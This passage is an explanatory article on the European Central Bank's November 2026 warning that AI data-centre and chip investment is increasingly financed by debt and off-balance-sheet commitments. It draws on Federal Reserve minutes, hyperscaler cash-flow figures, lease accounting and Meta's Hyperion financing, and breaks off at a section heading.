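# The European Central Bank's November 2026 warning about debt-financed AI investment

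## What the ECB warned of in November 2026

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro and supervises their largest banks. In mid-November 2026 it warned that companies building artificial intelligence (AI) were borrowing to pay for a growing share of their data centres and chips. If AI earns less than investors expect, losses could spread beyond the owners of technology shares to lenders, investment funds and even governments.

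The warning came in two steps. On 16 November Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, gave a speech at Frankfurt Euro Finance Week, a yearly gathering of bankers and investors. The ECB published it as *Risks and resilience in the euro area financial system* (2026). He said most of the risks on the ECB's list were old, but two, AI and sovereign (government) debt, "stand out very prominently" compared with a year earlier.

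The "key message" of Vujčić's speech was that Europe needs more finance from markets and that this must come with stronger safeguards, according to Morningstar's *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026). AI and government debt were his reasons for wanting the safeguards. He said that AI companies were turning to "opaque off-balance-sheet financing structures" and to circular deals, in which a chipmaker or cloud provider invests in an AI lab that then commits to buying its products. He expected the leading American technology companies to invest $5.5 trillion in total by 2030. He also pointed to a surge of initial public offerings (IPOs, a company's first sale of shares to the public) that could pass the dotcom record relative to the size of the US economy. He noted that such surges have often come at market peaks.

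On 18 November the ECB released its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the report that the speech had previewed. One sentence in it made headlines, including *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The ECB wrote that the rapid move into debt "invokes" those parallels. The dotcom bubble was the rush into internet shares in the late 1990s, and its collapse from 2000 mostly cost shareholders money. The subprime bubble was the boom in US mortgages for borrowers with weak credit, whose losses brought down banks and set off the financial crisis of 2008. Naming the two together makes sense only if a boom in shares is also turning into a boom in credit, which is roughly what the ECB thinks is happening.

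### What the Review is, and which part says what

The Financial Stability Review comes out twice a year. Its stated purpose is to make policymakers, the financial industry and the public aware of risks to the euro area financial system as a whole. The ECB prepares it with the Financial Stability Committee of the European System of Central Banks, which consists of the ECB and the EU's national central banks.

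The warning is not binding. The ECB can change interest rates and require a large bank to hold more capital, but the warning itself does neither, and the companies it mainly concerns are mostly American and outside the ECB's authority. The Review uses "risk" to mean something that could happen and would do damage if it did, so the warning is not a forecast of a crisis.

Of the document's parts, the foreword, signed by ECB vice-president Vujčić, and the overview come closest to an institutional position, and both are fairly restrained on AI financing. Vujčić writes that valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations", that AI firms keep adding debt to their balance sheets, and that circular financing makes it hard to gauge real demand. The overview calls AI financing opaque because of interlinked ownership and mutual purchase commitments. It also credits optimism about AI with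 supporting growth and markets through an energy shock, a point that is easy to miss in the press coverage.

The detailed case about debt comes from *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026), a signed study that the ECB published as Box 3 of the Review. The study, which Lichtenberg says has six ECB authors, describes the features that AI financing shares with the credit boom before 2008, including obligations that nobody books as debt and borrowing that builds up outside the banks. It can be called the ECB's view because the ECB chose to publish it, but a signed staff analysis commits the institution less than the foreword by its vice-president, Vujčić. Much of Box 3 is about obligations that companies do not record as debt, whereas the foreword is about debt that they do record. A reader who confuses the two will misjudge the size of both.

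The Review ends with three longer essays, which the ECB calls special features. Only one directly concerns how companies raise money for AI. It examines large IPOs, which the ECB thinks could be a sign of late-cycle exuberance, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). The other two cover the use of AI, one in banks and the wider economy and the other in cyberattack and defence. The risks from these uses would exist even if AI earned everything investors hope for.

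### The finance terms

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and what it owes on a given day. Suppose a company owns a data centre worth €100 million and owes a bank €60 million. The €60 million is debt, and the remaining €40 million, which belongs to the owners, is equity. If the data centre turns out to be worth only €70 million, the company still owes €60 million, so its equity shrinks to €10 million. If the value falls to €50 million, the owners have nothing left and the bank is €10 million short. This is why a central bank cares how companies pay for AI. A loss that equity can absorb usually harms only the shareholders, but a larger loss also harms the lender and perhaps whoever lent to the lender.

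A bond is a loan that investors can trade. A company might sell one for €100 and promise to pay back €105 a year later. The buyer's return, 5%, is the yield. If investors start to doubt the company and will pay only €98 for the same promise, the yield rises to about 7.1% (a gain of €7 on €98), and the company will have to offer about that much on its next bond. The credit spread is the extra yield over a safer bond of the same maturity. If a German government bond yields 3%, the spread in this example widens from 2 to about 4.1 percentage points. Widening spreads are often the first visible sign that lenders are worried.

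Non-banks are financial firms other than banks, such as investment funds, hedge funds, insurers and pension funds. A bank that needs cash quickly can normally borrow from the central bank, but a bond fund whose savers all want their money back in the same week generally has to sell bonds, whatever the price. Private credit means loans that funds make directly to companies, outside banks and public bond markets. For example, a fund might collect money from pension schemes and lend €500 million to the owner of a data centre. Because nobody trades that loan from day to day, outsiders can't use a market price to tell when it has gone bad.

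### How the ECB's language changed

Two years earlier, the ECB's worry about AI was about shares. Luis de Guindos, then the vice-president, spoke at the same Frankfurt conference on 18 November 2024. His speech, *Financial stability in the euro area* (2024), warned that the weight of a handful of companies in the stock market raised concern about "an asset price bubble connected to artificial intelligence". The Review that followed used nearly the same words, according to investingLive's *ECB sounds warning on "bubble" in AI stocks* (2024). De Guindos named smaller firms, owners of commercial property and poorer households as borrowers who might fail to repay, but did not mention technology companies as borrowers.

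In his November 2025 speech, *Financial stability in the euro area*, de Guindos (2025) spoke of high valuations and possible shocks to the "AI-related business models" of a few large American firms, but no longer used the word "bubble". The ECB's press release, *Financial stability vulnerabilities remain elevated given uncertainty over geoeconomic trends* (2025), listed "stretched valuations" first. Investment Executive reported that the Review named disappointing news on AI adoption as one thing that could change market sentiment. This time, the concern about borrowers was over companies that tariffs would hurt.

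The same 2025 speech contains most of the elements of the later warning. De Guindos spent several paragraphs on private markets, where funds invest in and lend to companies outside the stock exchange. In the euro area, these funds held a little over €700 billion, compared with about €30 trillion held by banks, and he judged the risk contained. But he recalled a lesson of 2008, that leverage, opacity and complex links between firms can together turn a local shock into a systemic crisis. He did not connect private markets or this lesson to AI.

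In spring 2026, the ECB focused mainly on war. In its briefing slides for the May 2026 edition of the *Financial Stability Review* (2026), it warned that a long conflict in the Middle East could test market sentiment and expose weak government finances, though it also tracked an index of AI "winners" against software shares. In November, the ECB connected these concerns. Colliander (2026) wrote in *ECB varnar*, a Swedish report on the speech, that the risk now extended beyond highly valued technology shares to record borrowing, financing that outsiders struggle to understand, and competition with governments for capital.

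The ECB had discussed AI and used the word "bubble" before 2026. In 2024 and 2025, its speeches discussed the risk that technology companies' shares might fall. The new concern in 2026 was these companies' borrowing, which a central bank has to think about differently from share prices.

### The Federal Reserve's October minutes

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published its own stability report on 17 November, the day before the ECB's Review. In it, the Fed counted more than $3 trillion in comparable commitments at seven technology companies, as Lichtenberg notes. On the same day as the Review, the Fed released the *FOMC Minutes, October 27-28, 2026* (2026), the record of the October meeting of the committee that sets US interest rates.

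Fed minutes don't name speakers, but they use words such as "most" and "a few" to show roughly how many participants shared a concern. According to CFi.CN's *美联储纪要鹰声大作* (2026), a Chinese account of the minutes, almost all participants discussed the risks if returns on AI investment disappointed investors. Most pointed out that AI-related debt was growing fast and that much of it ran through complex and opaque structures. Many discussed the consequences of a fall in AI-related prices, and a few said exposures were becoming concentrated in a small number of firms. The Fed's staff singled out off-balance-sheet leases and circular financing as possible amplifiers of losses, and Vujčić named the same two less than three weeks later.

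That agreement carries some weight, but less than two independent findings would, because both institutions were looking at the same boom and the same kinds of contract. The Fed's overall judgement was also milder than the passages on AI suggest. According to Eastmoney's *比加息更关键的纪要细节* (2026), the Fed thought vulnerabilities might amplify a shock slightly more than before. It was mainly concerned about high asset prices and hedge fund borrowing, and saw sound banks and households as a cushion.

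The minutes also matter to AI borrowers because they point to higher interest rates. The Fed raised rates in September for the first time since July 2023, then held them steady in October. *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show* (Rogers, 2026) reports that a few participants considered the October decision "a close call". Almost all participants thought that further increases would probably be appropriate. According to CFi.CN, many attributed part of the inflation to AI, as demand for the build-out squeezed supply and pushed up the price of consumer technology. ActionForex's *Fed Minutes Signal More Rate Hikes as AI Fuels Inflation* (2026) covers both this concern and the one about opaque debt. If the participants were right, the AI boom is helping to raise its own borrowing costs.

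### The argument in five premises

The ECB's argument is conditional and depends on all of its premises. Unrecorded commitments do little harm if AI earns enough to pay them. Disappointing earnings mainly hurt shareholders if little of the investment is financed by debt, or if the lenders can bear the loss. The premises are listed in order below.

1. *Investment in AI relies increasingly on debt.* The claim is about direction and speed. The largest technology companies can still pay for a great deal out of their own profits, so the premise does not require that they be short of cash today, only that borrowing is growing quickly enough to change who loses if the investment fails.

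2. *Much of the obligation is hidden.* Large technology companies sign contracts to use data centres and chips that somebody else owns, and the owners borrow against the promised payments. Box 3 describes such promises as "debt-like in economic terms", in the wording that Lichtenberg quotes, although US accounting rules keep them off the companies' balance sheets. The ECB puts the total at more than $4 trillion. "Hidden" here means hard to see in the headline debt figures. It does not mean secret, since the estimate rests on the companies' own filings.

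3. *Some of the demand is self-funded.* When a chipmaker finances its own customer, part of the chipmaker's sales is its own money coming back. The six authors of Box 3 argue that such deals inflate the expected revenues of both sides. How large that part is, the ECB does not claim to know, and Vujčić's complaint in the foreword is precisely that nobody can easily tell.

4. *Repayment depends on extraordinary earnings.* This is the premise with the least evidence available either way, because it concerns profits that companies have yet to make. The ECB named two things that could upset the expectations, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026): trouble with financing, and competition from cheaper AI models. The second is awkward for lenders in particular. Cheap models could make AI more useful to everybody and still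 leave the owners of expensive data centres unable to charge enough to cover their debts.

5. *Losses would spread.* A change of mood could carry losses from shares into bonds, the ECB said, by the account in EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026). Savers might then pull money out of investment funds, and the funds would have to sell other assets to repay them. European investors are directly exposed because technology companies now sell bonds in euros to cover part of their spending, a channel that Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) picks out. Euro area banks have little direct exposure to AI assets and ample capital, by the ECB's own assessment, so the danger to them runs through their ties to non-banks. Governments come into it because they borrow from many of the same investors, and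 Vujčić raised the possibility that AI companies' appetite for capital will push up what everyone else pays.

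## How AI investment moved from company cash to borrowed money

A company needs outside money when it spends more cash than its business brings in. Capital spending is what it pays for things that last for years, such as buildings, servers and chips. Operating cash flow is the cash its ordinary business generates after paying staff, suppliers and taxes. The funding gap is capital spending minus operating cash flow. If operating cash flow is larger, investors call the surplus free cash flow. Hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres, used to have plenty of free cash flow, but several had none in 2026.

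### The gap at Alphabet and its rivals

Alphabet, Google's parent company, is a useful case because it reported a large profit and a funding gap in the same quarter. Rijo (2026) gives the figures in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Between July and September 2026, Alphabet's operations generated $42.3 billion and it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment:

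$51.4 billion − $42.3 billion = $9.1 billion

In the same quarter of 2025, Alphabet had about $24 billion to spare.

A company can make a profit of $26.2 billion and still run short of cash because accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years it is in use. Alphabet generally assumes that a server lasts six years, so it deducts only a small part of the price of a server bought in September from this year's profit. These deductions, called depreciation, came to $8.4 billion in the quarter, less than a sixth of what Alphabet spent on new equipment.

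Some of the gap may be temporary, because Alphabet was building up an inventory of the AI chips it now sells to other companies and paid a large EU fine. But most of the change came from capital spending, which rose by more than $27 billion from a year earlier, while operating cash flow fell by about $6 billion.

Two of the other three big spenders were short of cash as well. The table combines figures from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) and Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉* (2026), a Chinese report on the same results.

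| Company | Capital spending, July–September 2026 | Free cash flow, same quarter | Planned capital spending, all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | −$33.5bn | about $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | +$18.6bn | about $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | −$2.1bn | $135–145bn |

Meta's operating cash flow of $32.8 billion nearly covered its capital spending. Together, the four companies spent 84% more than a year earlier and exceeded their operating cash flow by about $26 billion. That gap is a rough figure because they don't all measure capital spending in the same way. Microsoft, for instance, includes equipment it obtains on long leases and pays for gradually.

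The shortfall is also recent. Over the twelve months to September, the four companies together still had $62 billion of free cash flow, 70% less than a year earlier. Amazon was the exception, with a shortfall of $42 billion. The rating agency S&P Global expects the six hyperscalers it covers, including Oracle and SpaceX, to spend more cash than they generate in 2026 and 2027, and does not expect their cash flow to recover until 2029, according to Yicai.

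### The $5.5 trillion estimate

Vujčić's figure of $5.5 trillion by 2030 is an estimate of investment, not debt. How much of it companies will borrow depends on how fast their operating cash flow grows. Morningstar's and Colliander's accounts of his speech refer only to large American technology companies, without naming them or giving a starting year.

The four companies in the table plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. If the ECB's $5.5 trillion estimate starts in 2026 and covers only these four, about $3.8 trillion is left for 2028 to 2030, or roughly $1.25 trillion a year. Growth could therefore slow sharply after 2027 and spending would still reach the ECB's total. If the ECB counted more companies, each could spend even less.

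### Why companies with so much cash borrow

One reason companies borrow is to spend faster. Amazon's management told investors that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but that the opportunity would not last that long. Companies can also raise money early when they expect a large bill. In the third quarter, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes (a type of bond) and $12.4 billion of new shares, raising about $32 billion more than its funding gap. To meet its 2026 plan, it has to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter. If its operations generate as much cash as in the third quarter, the next gap will be $21–31 billion, which the extra $32 billion would cover.

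Debt is also cheaper than money from shareholders. Lenders accept a lower return because the company has to pay them first, and companies can usually deduct interest from their taxable profit. At a tax rate of 21%, a 5% loan costs about 4% after tax. Shareholders take more risk and might want 9% or 10%.

A third possible motive is to protect share buybacks, in which a company uses spare cash to buy its own shares from investors. Shareholders like buybacks, and a company can keep them going by borrowing for its data centres. This doesn't explain Alphabet's borrowing, though. According to Rijo, Alphabet bought back shares a year earlier but none in the third quarter of 2026, when it was selling new ones. AI spending had displaced its buybacks despite the borrowing.

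Finally, some arrangements let a company share the risk. Meta bears the whole loss if it builds a data centre with its own money and later has no use for it. If outside investors own most of the building and Meta rents it, those investors may bear part of the loss, depending on what Meta owes under the lease.

### Who lends, and who loses if the money doesn't come back

**Investment-grade bonds** come from companies that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Buyers such as pension funds, insurers and bond funds have a claim on the whole company. If one of Alphabet's data centres turns out to be useless, Alphabet still has to repay its bonds from what it earns on search advertising, and its shareholders take the loss. Bondholders lose money only if the company can't pay or if they sell after the bond's price has dropped.

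Most AI borrowing visible in public data is of this kind. By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt related to "advanced computing", the Federal Reserve's term for the AI build-out. Investment-grade technology companies issued most of it, according to Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the Fed's 13 November stability report.

**Bank loans** put the lending bank's own money at risk. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies involved in AI financing, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). This figure covers more than data-centre loans, as it includes exposure to large technology companies, utilities and private-credit vehicles. Through its exposure to those vehicles, a bank can lose money on a data centre even if another firm made the loan.

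**Private credit** works much like a bank loan, except that a fund lends the money and its investors take the loss if the borrower doesn't repay. If the fund has borrowed from a bank, the bank bears any loss the investors can't absorb. Vujčić said such funds were financing more and more AI infrastructure, but the amount is hard to establish. The Fed's $680 billion count excludes private placements, which companies arrange directly with a few investors. The Fed also noted that sizeable private-credit deals make total AI debt harder to measure.

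Some data centres belong to special-purpose vehicles, which are separate legal entities that own an asset and borrow against it. The bonds these vehicles issue depend on rent from the company using the building. Fitzgerald reports that Meta owns 20% of its data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which should cost $41 billion in total. Meta therefore contributes about $8 billion, and others must provide about $33 billion. Meta will start paying rent in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029.

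When a vehicle borrows to build a data centre, its lenders mainly care whether the tenant pays. If the data centre is unprofitable but the tenant has a long lease and can afford the rent, the tenant bears the loss. If the lease ends and nobody else wants the building, the vehicle's owners lose first and its lenders after them, unless the tenant has promised to make up the difference. Lenders therefore value a long lease from a rich tenant. The Bank of England has said that such commitments help vehicles raise debt, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that off-balance-sheet commitments at seven large technology companies have grown faster than recorded debt.

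With **securities backed by leases**, the owner of several data centres pools the rents and sells investors the right to receive them, usually in layers. Suppose investors pay $80 million for a senior layer, which is repaid first, and $20 million for a junior layer. If some tenants stop paying and the pool returns only $85 million, the senior investors get their $80 million back, while the junior investors get $5 million and lose the other $15 million. The senior layer is safer than any single lease in the pool as long as the tenants don't all get into trouble at once, which is more likely if they all depend on demand for AI.

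**Loans secured on chips** give the lender the right to seize and sell the borrower's AI chips. Chips can lose value quickly when newer models come out, and if demand for AI fell, many lenders might be trying to sell the same chips at once. As the Fed's report describes, chip manufacturers often reassure lenders with a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover the shortfall if the chips are worth less than an agreed sum. If the manufacturer guarantees $70 million and the chips sell for $40 million, it owes the lender $30 million. The guarantee moves the risk back to the manufacturer, which would probably be suffering from the same fall in demand.

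### Strong and weak borrowers

Of the four big spenders, only Microsoft covered its third-quarter investment with cash from its own operations. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening financial divide as rising costs force some of Microsoft's rivals to rely more on capital markets. Microsoft's restraint was partly unintended. It had planned to spend about $50 billion in the quarter but spent less because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late.

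Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have funding gaps to fill, but each also has a huge business that doesn't depend on selling AI. Oracle is in a weaker position. Its software and database business is profitable but far smaller than Microsoft's, so it has less income to cover the cost of its data centres. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power on AI chips, and developers that build data centres and lease them to others have no comparable older business. If their customers leave or can't pay, they have little else with which to repay lenders.

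The difference matters most when interest rates rise. If Alphabet and a developer each had to replace $10 billion of old debt with new debt that cost two percentage points more, each would pay an extra $200 million a year. Alphabet's operations generate that much in about half a day. A developer with $500 million a year left from its rents would lose 40% of it. The Bank of England has warned that weaker borrowers face higher refinancing costs, according to EconoTimes.

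Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, told two members of the European Parliament in a letter of 6 November that large bond sales had raised borrowing costs in dollars and euros even for the hyperscalers. Lagarde (2026) described AI-related bond issuance as "still at an early stage" and expected "a broader range of firms beyond hyperscalers" to drive its growth. If so, the average borrower will become financially weaker as total borrowing grows, and the past performance of Alphabet's bonds will be a poor guide to the risk.

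### Was the shift into debt rapid?

Estimates of AI borrowing in 2026 range from about $229 billion to more than $680 billion, mainly because they include different borrowers. The lowest comes from 金融界's *五大云厂商2026年至今发债2288亿美元* (2026), a machine-written summary of research by the Chinese broker Tianfeng Securities. Another article on the same site, *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026), also includes borrowing by data-centre developers. Austin Globe's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling* reports a forecast the bank made in June.

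| Borrowing included | Total for 2026 | Earlier figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds from five cloud companies | $228.8bn to 8 October | under $50bn in every year from 2018 to 2024 | 金融界 |
| Bonds from hyperscalers and data-centre developers | nearly $368bn to late October | less than a sixth as much in the same months of 2025 | 金融界 |
| AI-related debt worldwide, Morgan Stanley forecast | over $570bn for the full year | | Austin Globe |
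| AI-related debt, market estimate | $599bn | | EconoTimes |
| Debt related to advanced computing, Fed count without private placements | over $680bn to October | $130bn in all of 2023 | EconoTimes |

Even narrow counts differ. For bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone, EconoTimes gives a range of $228–296 billion. It also describes the $368 billion as investment-grade AI bonds, which isn't quite the same as bonds from hyperscalers and developers. But every count that has an earlier figure shows a steep rise. In the Fed's data, AI-related borrowing rose from less than 6% of investment-grade bond issuance by non-financial companies in 2023 to about 31% in 2026.

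The share of AI investment that debt pays for is harder to work out and requires combining sources. Fitzgerald writes that the four big spenders invested $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% of what they invested in all of 2024, which puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion. The five cloud companies sold less than $50 billion of bonds in 2024, or less than 20% of that total. In the first nine months of 2026, the four invested about $515 billion, and the five had sold $228.8 billion of bonds by early October, equal to about 44% of that investment.

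The 2025 figures allow only a rough upper limit on bonds as a share of investment. Hyperscalers and developers sold at most about $61 billion of bonds up to late October. The four companies invested about $114 billion in the third quarter, and if each of the two earlier quarters at least matched the 2024 quarterly average, they invested at least about $240 billion in nine months. Bonds therefore equaled no more than about a quarter of investment. The big jump in borrowing came after October 2025, which fits what the Fed observed, that strong cash flow had limited the hyperscalers' need for debt until this year.

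These percentages include Oracle's bonds but not its investment, which makes them too high. But they also leave out bank loans, private credit and most borrowing by separate vehicles, so they are too low as a measure of the whole build-out.

The four big spenders had $62 billion of free cash flow over the past year, so as a group they could have paid for all their data centres without selling bonds, although Amazon could not have done so alone. Some of the money they borrowed must have gone to other uses, such as paying dividends, replacing old debt or building up cash for future spending. Borrowing did grow rapidly, but most of these companies did not yet depend on lenders in 2026, and several could still have reduced their borrowing by investing less.

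## What the $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments consists of

The ECB's largest figure covers payments that technology companies have promised to make but that, unlike bonds and loans, do not yet appear on their balance sheets. Lichtenberg reports that the ECB put these commitments at more than $4 trillion for the second quarter of 2026 and called the sum "well in excess" of the companies' recorded liabilities.

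The estimate covers Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia, Broadcom and Anthropic. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rent out computing power, while Meta builds data centres mainly for its own products. Nvidia and Broadcom design chips and pay other firms to make them. Anthropic is an AI lab and a customer of several of the others. If Anthropic promises to pay a cloud company, and the cloud company promises to pay Nvidia, both promises count towards the total, even though the cloud company may use Anthropic's money to pay Nvidia. The $4 trillion is therefore not a forecast of how much the eight companies will spend on AI.

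The Fed's total of more than $3 trillion covers the same companies except Anthropic and is easier to break down. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) recalculated it from the seven companies' filings for the period ending closest to 30 June and got $3.18 trillion.

| Type of commitment | Amount at seven companies | When the company records a liability |
|---|---|---|
| Leases signed but not begun | $1.14 trillion | When the asset is ready for use |
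| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | As goods and services arrive |
| Guarantees for other companies | $115 billion | Mostly when a payment becomes probable |

The advisory firm's result is close to the Fed's. The firm read the Fed's chart by eye and estimated the leases at about $1.0 trillion and the total at about $3.07 trillion. The split is approximate because the firm could not tell exactly which contracts the Fed's staff had included with the guarantees.

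### Leases that have not begun

Until 2019, US companies could keep most of their rent obligations off the balance sheet for the whole life of a lease. A new accounting standard then made them record almost every lease longer than a year, but only from the day the landlord makes the asset available. A company that signs a lease in 2026 for a data centre opening in 2029 records no liability for those three years and mentions the lease only in the notes to its accounts.

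The tenant waits to record the liability because neither side has done its part yet. If the developer never finishes the building, the tenant normally owes no rent, so recording 15 years of rent as a liability would overstate what it owes. Once the building is ready, the tenant has to pay, even if it no longer needs the space.

Suppose a cloud company signs a 15-year lease at $1 billion a year, $15 billion in total, on a data centre that will take two years to build. The developer shows the lease to lenders and borrows $8 billion. At 6.5% interest, repaying the loan in equal instalments over the 15 years costs about $850 million a year, so the rent covers the repayments and leaves about $150 million a year. The lenders are relying on the cloud company's rent, but during construction the loan appears on the developer's balance sheet and the lease doesn't appear on the cloud company's.

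When the building opens, the cloud company records the present value of the rent. This is the amount that, if it earned interest from today, would be just enough to make all 15 payments. At 6%, with each year's rent due at the end of the year, it comes to:

$1 billion × (1 − 1.06⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.06 ≈ $9.7 billion

The company also records an asset of $9.7 billion, its right to use the building. No cash moves that day and equity stays the same, but the company looks more indebted. If it had $100 billion of assets and $40 billion of liabilities the day before, its liabilities rise from 67% of its equity to 83%. The lease liability then shrinks slowly. Nearly $0.6 billion of the first $1 billion of rent counts as interest, and the rest reduces the liability to $9.3 billion.

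Even then, a quick look at the company's debt may miss it, because companies usually list what they owe on operating leases separately from their bonds and loans. US rules distinguish operating leases, which are closer to ordinary renting, from finance leases, which resemble buying an asset on credit.

At the end of 2025, the five largest US hyperscalers had promised $969 billion in future data-centre rent, according to figures from the rating agency Moody's cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). Leases that had not yet begun accounted for $662 billion of this, or 113% of the five companies' debt as Moody's calculates it. By mid-2026, unstarted leases at the Fed's seven companies had reached $1.14 trillion by Cape Fear's count, including $329.1 billion at Microsoft. Some of the increase comes from including two more companies.

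Discounting makes the leases look much smaller, but if they were all like the one in the example, they would still add about $740 billion to the seven companies' recorded liabilities once the buildings opened. That would nearly double the companies' existing debt. EconoTimes reports that this debt had passed $800 billion by mid-2026, though Lichtenberg quotes Michael Barr, a Fed governor, as expecting it to do so only by the end of the year.

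### Purchase and take-or-pay contracts

The largest part of the Fed's total is orders that suppliers have not yet filled. Some are take-or-pay contracts, which oblige the buyer to pay for an agreed quantity even if it uses less. For example, a cloud company might promise a power producer $200 million a year for ten years for a fixed amount of electricity. If it needs only 60% of that electricity, it still owes the full $200 million a year.

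Sellers want these terms because they often have to build facilities before they can deliver. A power producer with a ten-year contract can borrow to build a plant, and a chipmaker with a large enough order can borrow to build a factory. Under US accounting rules, a company has to disclose a long-term take-or-pay contract in the notes to its financial statements if the contract helped the supplier finance the facilities that will provide the contracted goods or services.

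A company that discloses an order does not record a liability until the goods arrive or the service begins, because accountants treat the order as an exchange that has yet to happen. But if the company ordered the goods to resell and their expected value falls below the agreed price, it records the loss before delivery. A chip designer could therefore report losses on components it had not yet received.

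Alphabet has the largest purchase commitments that Cape Fear singles out, with $707.0 billion in contracts for supplies, energy and content. That is more than a third of the seven companies' combined purchase contracts, though the content has little to do with data centres. Nvidia has committed to buying $279 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity. Unlike Alphabet, it is buying mostly in order to sell. Its customers' payments will cover the $279 billion if they keep ordering, but if they stop, Nvidia will be left with components that few others want.

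Many purchase commitments also overlap with the companies' investment plans. If Microsoft has ordered servers for delivery in 2027, their cost is part of its off-balance-sheet commitments now and will be part of its capital spending then. Adding the ECB's $4 trillion to the $5.5 trillion of investment that Vujčić expects by 2030 could therefore count the same servers twice.

### Residual value guarantees and other backstops

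Like chipmakers, tenants can give residual value guarantees. A tenant promises the owner of a data centre that the building will be worth an agreed sum when the lease ends. The tenant records only what it will probably have to pay, which is usually nothing at the start, and discloses the maximum in the notes to its accounts.

Nearly all of the total is for the seven companies' own leases and orders. Guarantees, which are promises to cover other companies' obligations, make up about 4% in Cape Fear's count, or 2.3% without $43.8 billion of Alphabet's that it describes as credit backstops for data-centre vehicles. Alphabet has $51.4 billion of guarantees, Broadcom $29 billion, Meta $28 billion, Nvidia $3.5 billion and Oracle $3.3 billion.

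But the guarantees are growing quickly. On 17 August Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion at a campus in Ohio that the developer SB Energy is building and OpenAI will rent. Nvidia has to pay if a tenant becomes insolvent or fails to make up missed payments. The guarantee takes effect as the leases begin and shrinks over 20 years. Nvidia signed it after the end of the second quarter, the date of the ECB's estimate. Adding it to Cape Fear's count brings the guarantees to $220 billion, or about 7% of the total.

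Guarantees also let companies keep leases short. AI hardware has a useful life of only four to six years, according to Shaping Tomorrow, so companies are reluctant to commit to one site for much longer. But the building's lenders want assurance that someone will pay after the first few years, which a guarantee can provide.

If the lease on the data centre in the earlier example ran for four years instead of 15, with an option to renew, the tenant would record only the first four years' rent on opening day, unless it was reasonably certain to renew. The present value of that rent is about $3.5 billion, compared with $9.7 billion for the 15-year lease. A guarantee of the building's value would add nothing to the recorded liability unless a payment were probable. The lender might be almost as well protected as under the longer lease, but the tenant's recorded liability would be little more than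 a third as large.

### Meta's Hyperion data centre

The financing of Hyperion, a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana, involves a lease that has not started, a guarantee and a separate vehicle. The data centre belongs to a joint venture owned 80% by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, according to Lichtenberg, and 20% by Meta. The bonds that financed it were rated A+, the fifth-highest grade, and yielded 6.58%. If bonds at that yield paid for the full $27 billion, interest would be about $1.8 billion a year.

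A company normally consolidates the businesses it controls, adding all their assets and debts to its own. Under US rules, a company must consolidate a vehicle like Hyperion's if it both directs the activities that most affect the vehicle's results and stands to bear significant losses or receive significant gains, regardless of what percentage it owns. Meta does not consolidate the venture, so its balance sheet includes its investment but not the venture's full debt.

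This is legal, and Meta discloses it. *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) compares such vehicles with those of Enron, the energy company that used them to conceal its debts before collapsing in 2001. But it also explains that stricter rules and fuller disclosure have since changed what companies can do, and quotes the analyst Gil Luria's view that "Enron's crime was hiding them." The comparison helps show how hard these structures are to follow, but it is very weak evidence of fraud.

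When Meta announced the deal in October 2025, it said it would rent the whole campus for an initial four years, after which it can leave or use its options to extend the lease. It also gave the venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves during that time and the campus is worth less than an agreed sum, it may have to pay the difference, up to a cap of $28 billion, which is slightly more than the campus was expected to cost.

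Suppose Meta left after four years, when the agreed sum was $25 billion but the campus was worth only $10 billion. Meta would owe the $15 billion difference. Leaving would free it from future rent and from running a data centre it didn't need, but it would still bear most of the loss in value. Blue Owl and the bondholders would be exposed mainly if the loss exceeded the cap or Meta could not pay.

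Meta has so far recorded no liability for the guarantee. In a filing quoted in Cape Fear, it wrote that payments under the guarantee "are not probable". It has no lease liability yet either, because the rent in Louisiana does not start until 2029. Once it does, Meta will have to record the rent for the first four years, and for later years only if it is reasonably certain to stay.

Each of these steps follows a sensible rule, but the combined result is odd. Investors could treat Hyperion's bonds as safe because Meta would almost certainly pay, either in rent if it stayed or under the guarantee if it left. Yet Meta records almost nothing, because the lease has not begun and it does not expect to pay out on the guarantee.

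### The ECB, Federal Reserve and Nikkei counts

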